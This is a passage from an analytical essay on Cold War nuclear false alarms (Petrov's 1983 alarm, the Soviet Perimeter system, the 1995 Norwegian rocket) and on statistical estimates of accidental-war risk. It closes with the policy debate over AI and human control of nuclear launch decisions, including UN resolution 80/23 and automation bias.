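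| What if Petrov had confirmed the alarm? | Frightened leaders would have believed it | At least three higher levels of command would still have assessed it |
| What would the leaders have ordered? | Retaliation | At most a preliminary command, with no launch before nuclear explosions on Soviet soil |

The political situation supports Blair's view. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its autumn exercises as cover for a first strike. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader by September 1983, had been head of the KGB in 1981, when he told his officers that their main objective was not to miss American preparations for a nuclear attack.

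Soviet officials had also been interested in launching on warning. They raised the idea at the arms talks in 1970, and according to Podvig's history, the 1972 plan for an integrated warning system was meant to make it possible. In March 1983 the defence minister denied that the Soviet Union was adopting launch on warning, but his denial is weak evidence either way.

*Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) points out that the Soviet radar network had gaps and that Oko could not see missiles launched from submarines. A government planning to launch on warning would have needed to close those gaps. Soviet planners apparently wanted only to detect a massive attack, because they were confident that enough forces would survive a small one. They also expected a crisis to give them hours or days to prepare their forces.

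Podvig told Korducki that the alarm would have gone to the command centres of the air defence forces and the General Staff before it reached the political leadership. If the leaders had taken it seriously, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only allowed the system to transmit a launch order. The order itself would have required evidence of nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union. He had been less sure in 2000, when he and his co-authors wrote that it was unclear who could have ordered a launch in 1983 and called the incident "all but disastrous".

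The number of levels above Petrov is only partly reassuring, because levels that relied on the same satellite data could all have made the same mistake. Radar would have begun to contradict that data about 15 minutes after the supposed launches, so the leaders only needed to wait for this separate check. According to Podvig, their procedures required them to wait even longer, but Blair feared that they would not wait at all.

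The Soviet warning system had also produced false alarms before 1983. According to the list on GlobalSecurity.org, staff testing a backup computer in March 1979 put it into live operation with a simulated American missile still connected. Eight months later, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens. In July 1978, another Soviet computer had treated a Chinese test missile as an attack for 25 seconds, because programmers had simplified the map of the Soviet border to save memory. These cases are poorly documented, but they fit Podvig's claim that the Soviet military had established ways of checking an alarm.

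Podvig has the better argument about this alarm. The system reported only five missiles, the Soviet Union could have waited before responding, and nothing suggests that its forces were ready to launch on satellite data alone. Blair's general worry is harder to dismiss, because frightened leaders might not follow a plan to wait for explosions. Petrov could not have known what Soviet leaders would do, so his decision deserves credit even if it did not prevent a war.

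### Perimeter

If a country waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, the first ones might kill the people who are supposed to give the order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the system after which Hoffman named his book, to deal with this problem. Its rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

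In Hoffman's account, the leadership first had to activate Perimeter, probably during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communications with the General Staff failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, the "dead hand" of Hoffman's title, but the leadership apparently decided against it. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, so it could not have responded to Petrov's alarm.

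Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from people who worked on Soviet command systems. One of them, Valery Yarynich, argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Unlike the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, Perimeter could be useful even if the enemy didn't know about it, because it could calm Soviet leaders.

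It is less clear how much protection the officers in the bunker provided. They would have been cut off from their commanders, with instructions to follow and little information beyond their instruments, so they might not have been able to tell if the instruments were wrong. A RAND study summarised by Russia Matters lists a false indication of attack from this kind of system as one of three possible routes to an unintended nuclear war. The error would have to coincide with a loss of communications while the system was active. That is very unlikely in peacetime, but less so during a conventional war in which an enemy was bombing command posts.

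### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, on the Norwegian coast, to study the northern lights. Russian radars detected it, and it looked as if it could be the start of an American attack, because a missile from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea might explode high above Russia to blind its radars before the main strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

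The radar detection is well established, but the briefcase's role is less certain. The main evidence is Yeltsin's own statement, and he had reason to appear alert and in command because his war in Chechnya was going badly. The briefcase also let a president consult his advisers, so opening it did not mean he was about to order a launch.

Geoffrey Forden wrote in a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute that, of four major false alerts, satellites caused the one in 1983 and helped reassure leaders during the other three, including Russia's in January 1995. Russia's satellites were in good condition at the time. According to Podvig's figures, the Oko system kept eight or nine satellites in high orbits until 1996, with a geostationary one as backup. But Oko could not detect missiles launched from submarines, so it could show only that no larger attack had followed from American soil, not that the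 object off Norway was harmless. Two newer satellites could watch parts of the Atlantic, but the military did not accept that system into service until 1996.

*How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today*, a commentary Common Dreams published on the anniversary in 2015, argues that Russia's lack of good satellite sensors had made such events more dangerous and proposes that Western countries supply the technology. Forden and colleagues had warned in 2000 that the decay of the Russian network was increasing the risk of accidental war. By 2003 Podvig, one of those colleagues, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion, because he thought Russian officers knew how poor the system had become and would give its warnings less weight.

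In May 2001 a fire at Serpukhov-15 cut contact with all four of the remaining satellites, and Russia had no warning from space for almost four months. No crisis followed, as Podvig's view would suggest, but relations with the United States were calm that summer, so this was a weak test. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) still counts a launch caused by a false alarm among the serious risks of both countries' arsenals, and argues that cutting the missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce that risk.

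## How close the false alarms came to war: estimates and disputes, 1986–2026

Blair and Podvig disagreed about what frightened Soviet leaders would have done in 1983, and no surviving document settles the question. Other researchers tried to estimate the danger numerically. In the most detailed estimate, the top of the likely range was 350 times the bottom, partly because nobody has observed how often leaders would launch in response to a convincing false alarm.

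### False alarms in a long crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, under a policy of launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They urged the superpowers to dismantle weapons with short flight times and improve their communications.

Flight time matters because an alarm becomes dangerous if the staff cannot explain it before leaders have to decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) adapted this part of the earlier model, assuming that the staff explain most alarms quickly and a few much more slowly. If alarms take an average of *y* minutes to explain and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the probability that an alarm is still unexplained when the time runs out is e^(−*w*/*y*).

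Their *Appendix and Supplement* gives 3.5 minutes as the middle of the range for *y*. An American president warned of land-based missiles might have about 20 minutes, by which time only 3 alarms in 1,000 would remain unexplained. With submarine missiles, the president might have about 3 minutes, and 400 in 1,000 would remain unexplained. For Russian leaders facing submarine missiles, the most likely figure was zero minutes.

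The estimate of one half is the chance of a severe false alarm during a long crisis. The chance of war also depends on how often such crises happen and whether leaders would launch. If such a crisis came once in 50 years and leaders launched in half of the cases with a severe alarm, the risk of war by this route would be one in 200 per year. The crisis rate and the launch rate are both guesses.

An officer should also take the same alarm more seriously during a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once a century. Hart and Goldwater's figures work out at 98 possible-threat conferences a year, so the chance that any one of them concerned a real attack would be about 1 in 9,800. Now suppose that a 30-day crisis carries a 10 per cent chance of attack. At the usual rate, there would be about eight false warnings in that time, so the chance that any one warning was real would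 rise to about 1 in 80.

The officer then receives evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm. This raises the probability of an attack to about 1 per cent in peacetime and about 55 per cent in the crisis. The officer has reasoned correctly both times, but in the crisis a false alarm looks more likely to be real than not.

NORAD's procedures added to this danger. According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them could justify a high-confidence report of an attack. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a single false sensor report could be enough. Dual phenomenology would then give no protection, because the intelligence would count as the second source. NORAD's fear of sabotage also justified treating the unexplained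 loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack. Under that rule, a loss of contact like the one in November 1961 would have counted as such a sign.

### The fault tree of 2013

Barrett and his colleagues wanted a yearly figure that covered both crises and calm periods. They used a fault tree, a diagram nuclear plant engineers use to work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the main branch, a false alarm is serious enough to prompt a threat assessment conference, officers escalate it to a missile attack conference, and leaders decide to launch. Another branch covers a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

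They did not know the right value for most of the inputs, so they gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

| Input | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences in each country | None or two a year | American counts for 1977–1983 |
| A crisis between the United States and Russia | Most likely once in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
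| Leaders launch after a convincing false alarm in a calm period | One time in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Leaders launch after a convincing false alarm in a crisis | Anything from never to always, half on average | No cases |

The average result was a 2 per cent chance per year that either country would launch because of a false alarm. The median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders never believed an alarm in a calm period, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. Barrett and colleagues used "launch on warning" for acting on one kind of sensor and "launch under attack" for acting on two, so neither term required an explosion. They assumed that both countries would require two kinds of sensor in calm periods and only one in a crisis.

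A simplified calculation with average values suggests where the risk in calm periods comes from. The two countries together have about 1.7 serious alarms a year, or 63 over the 37 years the model covers. The model counts none of them as escalated. Its formula estimates the chance of an event that has not happened in *n* opportunities as 1/(*n* + 2), so the next alarm has a 1 in 65 chance of escalating. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by 1/3, the chance that leaders then launch, gives a risk of 0.9 per cent a year.

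That estimate is based almost entirely on alarms that did not lead to war. Because 63 harmless alarms cannot prove that the next will be harmless, the formula must assign some risk to it. But the formula starts by treating every probability as equally likely, and with such a short record the result still depends heavily on that assumption. Halving the number of alarms would also not halve the estimated risk, because there would be less evidence that officers dismiss them.

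The one case of a leader considering a launch is also doubtful. Podvig wrote in 2025 that Yeltsin very probably did not use his nuclear briefcase on the day of the Norwegian rocket. No disinterested source with knowledge of the matter had confirmed that he did, and there was some evidence that officials demonstrated it to him the next day. If Podvig is right, the model loses its only example of a leader who held back, and the average chance of a launch in a calm period rises from a third to a half. It is hard to accept that removing a supposed near miss should raise the estimated danger, and this shows how much the estimate reflects a lack of data.

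Barrett and colleagues advised readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any particular value. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If each took its forces off alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the risk fell to 0.5 per cent. The second result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a country could not launch on a false alarm while its forces were off alert.

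Other estimates were close to theirs. Martin Hellman, who explains the general method in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, had put the risk that deterrence would fail for any reason at about 1 per cent a year. Barrett's median for false alarms alone is almost as high, so if both figures were right, deliberate war would add very little to the risk. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) used Bayesian statistics to estimate the chance of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years, whether from a crisis, a conventional war, or an accident or misperception, at more than 50 per cent. Spread evenly, a 50 per cent chance over 66 years is also about 1 per cent a year.

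The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and all three had to fit a history without a nuclear war. According to RAND, the United States did not appear to consistently use any method to assess the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war.

### What four harmless alarms can rule out

Barrett and colleagues also checked their result against the historical record. If the yearly risk had been above 8 per cent, the chance of getting through 37 years without such a war would have been less than 5 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk that high, but it can't show whether the risk was 2 per cent or practically nothing.

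The same reasoning applies to individual alarms. If the four best-known ones, from October 1960, November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, each had the same probability *q* of leading to war, the chance that all four would pass safely is (1 − *q*)^4. That chance is 5 per cent when *q* is about 53 per cent, so four alarms without a war cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a risk of up to about 53 per cent each.

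A risk of zero would produce the same record, so the record does not show that 53 per cent is likely. It is also unclear which alarms to count. Counting all 147 possible-threat conferences of 1979 and early 1980 lowers the upper limit to about 2 per cent, but most of those events reveal little about how people would react to a screen full of missiles. Few people would believe that the moonrise had a 53 per cent chance of starting a war, because of details such as the missing impact predictions, and a count of alarms cannot replace that kind of evidence.

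### The catalogues and their critics

Many people know of the alarms from lists of near misses. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London research institute Chatham House, lists 13 incidents of "near nuclear use" between 1962 and 2002. Only four began with a warning system: the NORAD alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, Petrov's alarm, and the Norwegian rocket. The others included two crises between India and Pakistan, the failed Soviet coup of 1991, and a NATO exercise.

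*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, concluded that the probability of inadvertent nuclear use was "higher than had been widely considered". It said that people had several times saved the day, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance". Disobedience is a poor description of what happened in the false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD officers followed procedure by holding a conference to compare what they saw. Petrov reported his judgement to his superiors. If people prevented a disaster by doing their jobs, that strengthens the case for good procedures and weakens the claim that luck prevented it.

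Campaigners have drawn firmer conclusions from such incidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argued for taking missiles off high alert because leaders would have minutes to decide and would rely on "error-prone" sensors. Kimball called the November 1979 alarm one of the most dangerous of the nuclear age. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) went further, writing that past near misses "demonstrate that failure is likely". That conclusion depends on how probable war was each time, which a list of incidents does not show.

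Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, reviewed the supposed close calls since 1945 and doubted that they had been so close. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) was also sceptical, writing in *How Dangerous?* that the last real threat of thermonuclear war had arguably been the Cuban missile crisis, more than 50 years earlier. If he is right, none of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 was a near miss.

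Podvig has made the most detailed sceptical argument about a single alarm, the one in September 1983. He wrote that satellite alarms reached the Soviet General Staff fairly regularly, and that there is no evidence that it considered acting on this one. He thinks officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, and that accounts of the danger are "somewhat exaggerated". He also reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid strike, though nobody could test whether they had met that target.

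Podvig's argument is less reassuring about a false alarm today than about the one in 1983, because it relies heavily on the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons after reliable data show ballistic missiles on their way to Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and he expects that the basic procedures have not changed.

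Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the 2014 report, has continued to argue that luck played a part. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* he reviews research on the limits of predicting and controlling nuclear crises, and warns that overconfidence about control is dangerous. Luck and control can both contribute. In November 1979 the officers had separate lines to the sensors by design, but it was luck that the alarm didn't come during a confrontation with Moscow. The lines would probably help again, but another false alarm could come at a worse time.

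Chatham House (2022) noted "a great deal of debate" about what counts as a near miss and whether certain cases had been close calls. Two of the three cases it chose to study in detail were Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket, and Podvig disputes the standard accounts of both.

### Missing cases and exaggerated ones

Any list of alarms includes only those made public. Lewis and colleagues warned that their 13 incidents might be "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg". They found little public information about China or North Korea. They also knew that the United States and Britain could look more careless than countries that release no documents, because they release more. Even the American record is incomplete, because NORAD chose not to publish its false alarm rates after the mid-1980s. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation adds that people involved in an incident may keep quiet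 to avoid blame.

The political scientist Andrew Bennett has suggested that a better list of close calls could at least help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk, because there are presumably more close calls than the public knows about. His argument is sound for the number of incidents, but the risk also depends on how dangerous each one was, and a list that omits many incidents can still exaggerate the danger of those it includes. Retellings have inflated the moonrise alarm to as many as a thousand missiles, and have attached Brzezinski's three o'clock call to different alarms to suit the story.

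In every known false alarm, people held back from launching a nuclear weapon, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often people would fail to do so. This is the most important gap in the evidence. A mistaken launch might have killed many of the people who would otherwise have studied it.

People have made smaller mistakes of the same kind. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one centre recognised the mistake, and that centre put its unit on alert. The other officers' response is encouraging, but the order could only raise readiness, and Soviet missile systems could not physically carry out a launch order in normal peacetime conditions. This was also only one incident, and the officers might have responded differently in a crisis.

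### The alarms under two automatic rules

We can also use the four alarms as a rough test of machine launch authority. Suppose a computer had controlled the missiles on each date. Under one hypothetical rule, it would launch as soon as any channel reported an attack. Under another, it would launch only if two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radars, both reported one.

| Alarm | One channel is enough | Two kinds of sensor must agree |
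|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Launches on the radar alarm from Thule | Does not launch, because only a radar reported an attack |
| November 1979 | Launches on NORAD's display | Does not launch if it reads the sensors directly |
| June 1980 | Launches on SAC's display | Does not launch if it reads the sensors directly |
| September 1983 | Launches on the satellite report | Does not launch, because the radars detected nothing |

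These cases are strong evidence against the first rule, which fails in every one. An American machine following it would have launched three times in 20 years and a Soviet one once, and any of those launches could have started a nuclear war.

A machine following the second rule would have avoided a launch in all four false alarms, as the people on duty did, so these alarms are only weak evidence against the rule. They do not prove it safe either, because four successes cannot exclude a failure rate of up to 53 per cent for either the machine or the people. Someone who wants to keep a human decision needs reasons to think that the rule would fail in a case that has not happened yet.

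One such reason is that a fault in the computer comparing the two signals can imitate both. If a computer had controlled the launch decision in November 1979 and taken its data from NORAD's display instead of the sensors, it might have launched missiles in response to the simulated attack, even under the second rule.

A similar false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union in January 1978. Podvig describes how the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting party official how the system worked. The simulated attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land. The second rule would have held because only a radar site was involved, but an exercise that fed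 simulated data to both radars and satellites could have defeated it.

A fault in a shared computer can undo the protection of having two independent sensors. If such a fault produced false warnings from both sensors once in 50 years, the machine would launch by mistake about once in 50 years. Improving the sensors would barely lower that rate if their own false alarms already almost never coincided.

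Two working sensors can also give the same warning when there is no attack. The Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real, and satellites and radars could both have detected them correctly while their destination was still uncertain. A stricter rule could require a reliable prediction of where the missiles would land, or exclude small numbers of them. Each condition would prevent some mistakes, but also use up time or give an attacker a way to avoid triggering the machine.

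Deception is harder to guard against, because an intruder who wanted to cause a launch would try to forge both reports at once, and calculations that assume independent errors would no longer apply. NTI has urged nuclear-armed countries to keep checking their warning and command systems for weaknesses that a cyberattack could exploit. Terrorists might not need to forge anything if they could set off a real nuclear explosion that looked like the start of an enemy attack. In Barrett's model, this danger was much smaller than that of ordinary false alarms, but the model assumed that terrorists would not choose a moment of crisis. A group that wanted to start a war would have good reason to wait for one.

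A forgery good enough to fool the computer might also fool a president, especially one with five minutes to decide. But the computer has an added weakness, because anyone who learned its rule would know exactly what to forge. A person might still ask, as Petrov did, why an enemy would start a war with so few missiles. None of the four alarms was a deliberate forgery, so they provide no direct evidence of how well a person or a computer would detect one.

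## The false alarms in the debate over AI and nuclear command, 2018–2026

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) began to cite the false alarms in the late 2010s, and most have relied on just one. *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, opens with Stanislav Petrov in his bunker. Scharre, a former Army sniper who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, asks what a machine would have done in Petrov's place. He answers that it would have followed its program "without ever understanding the consequences of its actions".

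He then tells a story of his own from 2004, when a girl of five or six, herding two goats, slowly circled his sniper team on the Afghan border and reported their position by radio. The laws of war would have let the team shoot her, because they define combatants by behaviour rather than age, but nobody suggested it. A machine instructed to kill lawful targets would have shot her. That would have been wrong even though the machine had its facts right, whereas Petrov's problem was to find out whether there were any missiles.

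The Petrov story is the weaker of the two as an argument against machines. A machine would have followed its program, but the program could have included Petrov's main reasons for doubt, that five missiles were too few and that the radars had detected nothing. His other reason, distrust of a new system, is harder to program. A designer can include an error rate for the sensors, but the people who had just rushed Oko into service had little basis for estimating one.

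In Scharre's account, Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even. A program that compared expected losses could also have waited at those odds, since five missiles would have left most of the Soviet arsenal intact, but only if its designers had thought about the value of waiting. That condition is perhaps the best version of Scharre's point. Scharre also overstates how immediate the stakes were by imagining Petrov telling Soviet command to fire, which was not Petrov's decision.

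### An American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known argument for the other side in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that the United States might need a computer able to order nuclear retaliation because new weapons were leaving leaders too little time to decide. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact.

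Under Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin's plan, the president would choose responses in advance. The system would detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces to carry out that response. Lowther and McGiffin pointed out that this went well beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, because the computer would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. Perimeter would have required nuclear explosions before a launch, and a few officers would have taken the last step. The American system would have combined launch on warning with machine launch authority.

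They also considered three other responses to the shortage of time. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before it retaliated. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike. Or it could put fast missiles close to Russia and China, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin thought each option had serious drawbacks, and said their main concern was not which one the country chose.

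They expected a narrow system choosing among planned options to be easier to build than one that learned, because a program can learn the board game Go from millions of games, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They conceded that AI's failures were "numerous".

They left out the history of warning and mentioned no actual false alarm, though they expected readers to think of *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames* and answered that such fiction was becoming reality. They worried that a president would respond too late. A computer that responds to an attack that isn't happening makes the opposite error, and a faster response does nothing to prevent it. As with Garwin's scheme of 1979, the plan would make the country safer only if it deterred more real attacks than it caused mistaken launches, but they didn't estimate either number.

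The press also alluded to fiction. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted the proposal's "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply published on the same website that September, began by disputing that time was running out. O'Brien pointed out that Russia's new hypersonic glider was slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more warning. Its target would be harder to predict, but the president would probably know how many gliders were coming. Russia's nuclear torpedo could threaten ports but not Strategic Command's base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines could certainly surprise Washington, as they could during the Cold War.

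O'Brien then asked how a computer would know what was happening. Go players can see every piece on the board, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would have spent months feeding false data to American sensors, and would attack the satellites and communication links once fighting began. A system that reacted to every gap in its data would be dangerous, but one that ignored such gaps would be no better than the people it replaced.

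He didn't cite a false alarm either, though November 1961 would have been a good example for him. When SAC lost contact with both the radars and Colorado Springs, a computer would have needed a rule for interpreting the silence. Treating it as an attack could have started a war over a telephone fault, while treating it as a fault could have let an enemy delay retaliation by cutting the lines.

O'Brien preferred cheaper ways to gain time, such as mobile command posts, sealed orders aboard submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. He accepted AI as an aid to decisions. The false alarms are harder to interpret on the narrower question of whether AI should have that role.

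### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to human control. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have barred autonomous nuclear launch, and Congress addressed the subject again in the defence act for 2025. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States jointly affirmed the need for human control.

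A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, brought together several of these promises, which differ in how much of the chain from sensor to missile they cover.

| Who made the statement | What people must control | Does it cover the warning a leader receives? |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not explicitly |
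| France and the United Kingdom | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision | Yes, if the warning is critical |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI | Yes, in general terms |

A government could comply with the wording of the Chinese and American promise and still give its president a computer-written warning that nobody had checked. The French and British wording would rule that out, at least if officials applied the word "informing" strictly.

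The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It listed ways in which AI might cause an accidental launch, including malfunctions, intrusion, invented outputs and shorter response times. The resolution does not mention any past false alarms. It relies instead on the general weaknesses of the technology, which avoids disputes over how dangerous any one alarm was but leaves out the only practical experience anyone has.

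Six countries without nuclear weapons, including Austria and Mexico, had proposed the text, according to United Nations records. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents listed by the United Nations include the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

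Three of the opponents had already promised human control, and these votes do not mean that the governments wanted machines to launch missiles. The United States' *Explanation of vote* on a broader resolution about military AI rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the vote on the nuclear text as consistent with that view. It also reports a warning from former military officials and other experts that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decisions. Something close to this happened at NORAD in 1979, although the false data came from a test and not from an enemy.

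Life.ru's *Человек против алгоритма* (2026) ("Man against the algorithm") reports that Vladimir Putin cited Petrov's case on 1 October 2026 at the annual meeting of the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign policy forum. According to 72news.ru's *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году* (2026), he said that "any algorithm" would have treated the signal as a clear reason to strike back while the missiles were still in the air. He added that everything could have turned out very differently with AI in Petrov's place.

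The claim about "any algorithm" is too strong, since one that required confirmation from a second sensor would not have launched, and Podvig disputes that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning in 1983. Still, the leader of a country that had voted against the UN resolution ten months earlier was now making the resolution's main argument, using an example missing from its text.

India's delegate Manish Tewari told the United Nations disarmament committee on 19 October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans," according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India also renewed its call, first made in 1998, for countries to take their nuclear weapons off high alert. A promise of human control doesn't give people more time to recognise a false alarm, but taking weapons off high alert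 would.

### The officer who believes the computer

Hardly anyone in government proposes letting AI launch nuclear weapons, so comparing Petrov with a machine in his place may miss the more likely danger. AI would more probably sort the sensor data, assess the threat and advise an officer, who might simply believe it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, had already drawn this lesson from the 1983 false alarm by imagining a different officer on duty that night who "simply trusted the early warning system".

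In some versions of the story, including Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from a book on AI and war, Soviet protocol required Petrov to base his decision on the computer readouts. Petrov thought his superiors would have put up little resistance if he had reported an attack. "Nobody would have said a word against it," he said in an interview quoted in Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* He was guessing about his colleagues, but if he was right, adding more people above him would not have added much protection.

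Even with a person formally in control, the risk from false alarms depends heavily on how often officers catch the computer's errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a computer wrongly reports an attack once in 20 years. If officers with their own sources of information catch 99 of every 100 such errors, a false report gets past them about once in 2,000 years. If they have come to trust the computer and catch only half, one gets past them about every 40 years, even though the computer is just as accurate.

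An officer who has seen a system give a thousand correct assessments has good reason to trust the next one. Petrov, by contrast, already distrusted Oko, and the officers of June 1980 saw absurd numbers that differed from one command post to the next. Software that reconciled those displays into a single assessment would have removed one of the best clues that something was wrong.

Experience in conventional war suggests how AI changes the work people do. Arab News reports that machine-learning systems helped Israeli analysts go from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. That is more than 700 times the old rate, so unless the number of reviewers grew almost as fast, each target received far less attention. Choosing targets over months is a different job from judging a missile warning, but the example shows how people could approve every decision and check very few of them.

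### Could better software have prevented the alarms?

There is a reasonable case that AI would make false alarms rarer. Lowther and McGiffin quote Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, who thought that machine learning could make existing warning systems better at detection and help analysts compare information from different sources. O'Brien agreed and gave an example from 1962, when American photographs showed a Soviet cargo ship loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. Software that made such connections at once could steady leaders in a crisis by showing them when they were not under attack as well as when they were.

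Explaining alarms faster would also help. In the model that Barrett and his colleagues used, alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to explain, so about 18 per cent would remain unexplained after six minutes. If software halved the average, that share would fall to about 3 per cent. This assumes that the software's explanations are correct.

Fewer alarms do not necessarily mean less danger, however. In the earlier example of a century with 100 false alarms and one real attack, any one alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real. If AI removed 90 of the false alarms and still caught the attack, that chance would rise to 1 in 11. Officers would be right to take each alarm more seriously, but they would also be more likely to act on a false one. If they became more than ten times as likely to do so, the overall risk of a mistaken launch would rise.

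The old false alarms give only modest support to the case for AI. AI might have helped in October 1979, when the radar at Mount Hebo may have mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile, or in 1962, when satellites confused American radars. But the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from computers and communications while the sensors were working properly, and none of NORAD's repairs needed AI.

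Nobody has ever recorded a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a detection program that learns from examples at least partly on simulated ones. NORAD's test data of November 1979 simulated an attack, and a program trained this way might have mistaken them for a real one with great confidence.

### Leveson's engineering objection

Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who had criticised both schools of accident theory, wanted no AI in these systems at all. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she attributed the harmless outcome of the false alarms more to "the very conservative engineering approach" behind the systems than to luck or alert officers. Designers had kept software out of the most critical functions and relied on simple mechanical devices, which they could analyse thoroughly.

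This explanation fits the weapons better than the warning system. GAO had found little that was conservative about how the Air Force built NORAD's computers. The country was protected because nobody had connected their software directly to the missiles. Read that way, her account supports keeping the two unconnected and gives less credit to the engineers in Colorado.

She objects to AI because nobody can provide enough evidence that it is safe. Engineers can estimate how often a metal part will break because such failures are random, but software does the same wrong thing whenever the same situation arises, and nobody can test every situation in advance. She gave an example in which every part worked. A Navy pilot followed his test plan and aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. The software was designed to choose another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was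 in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

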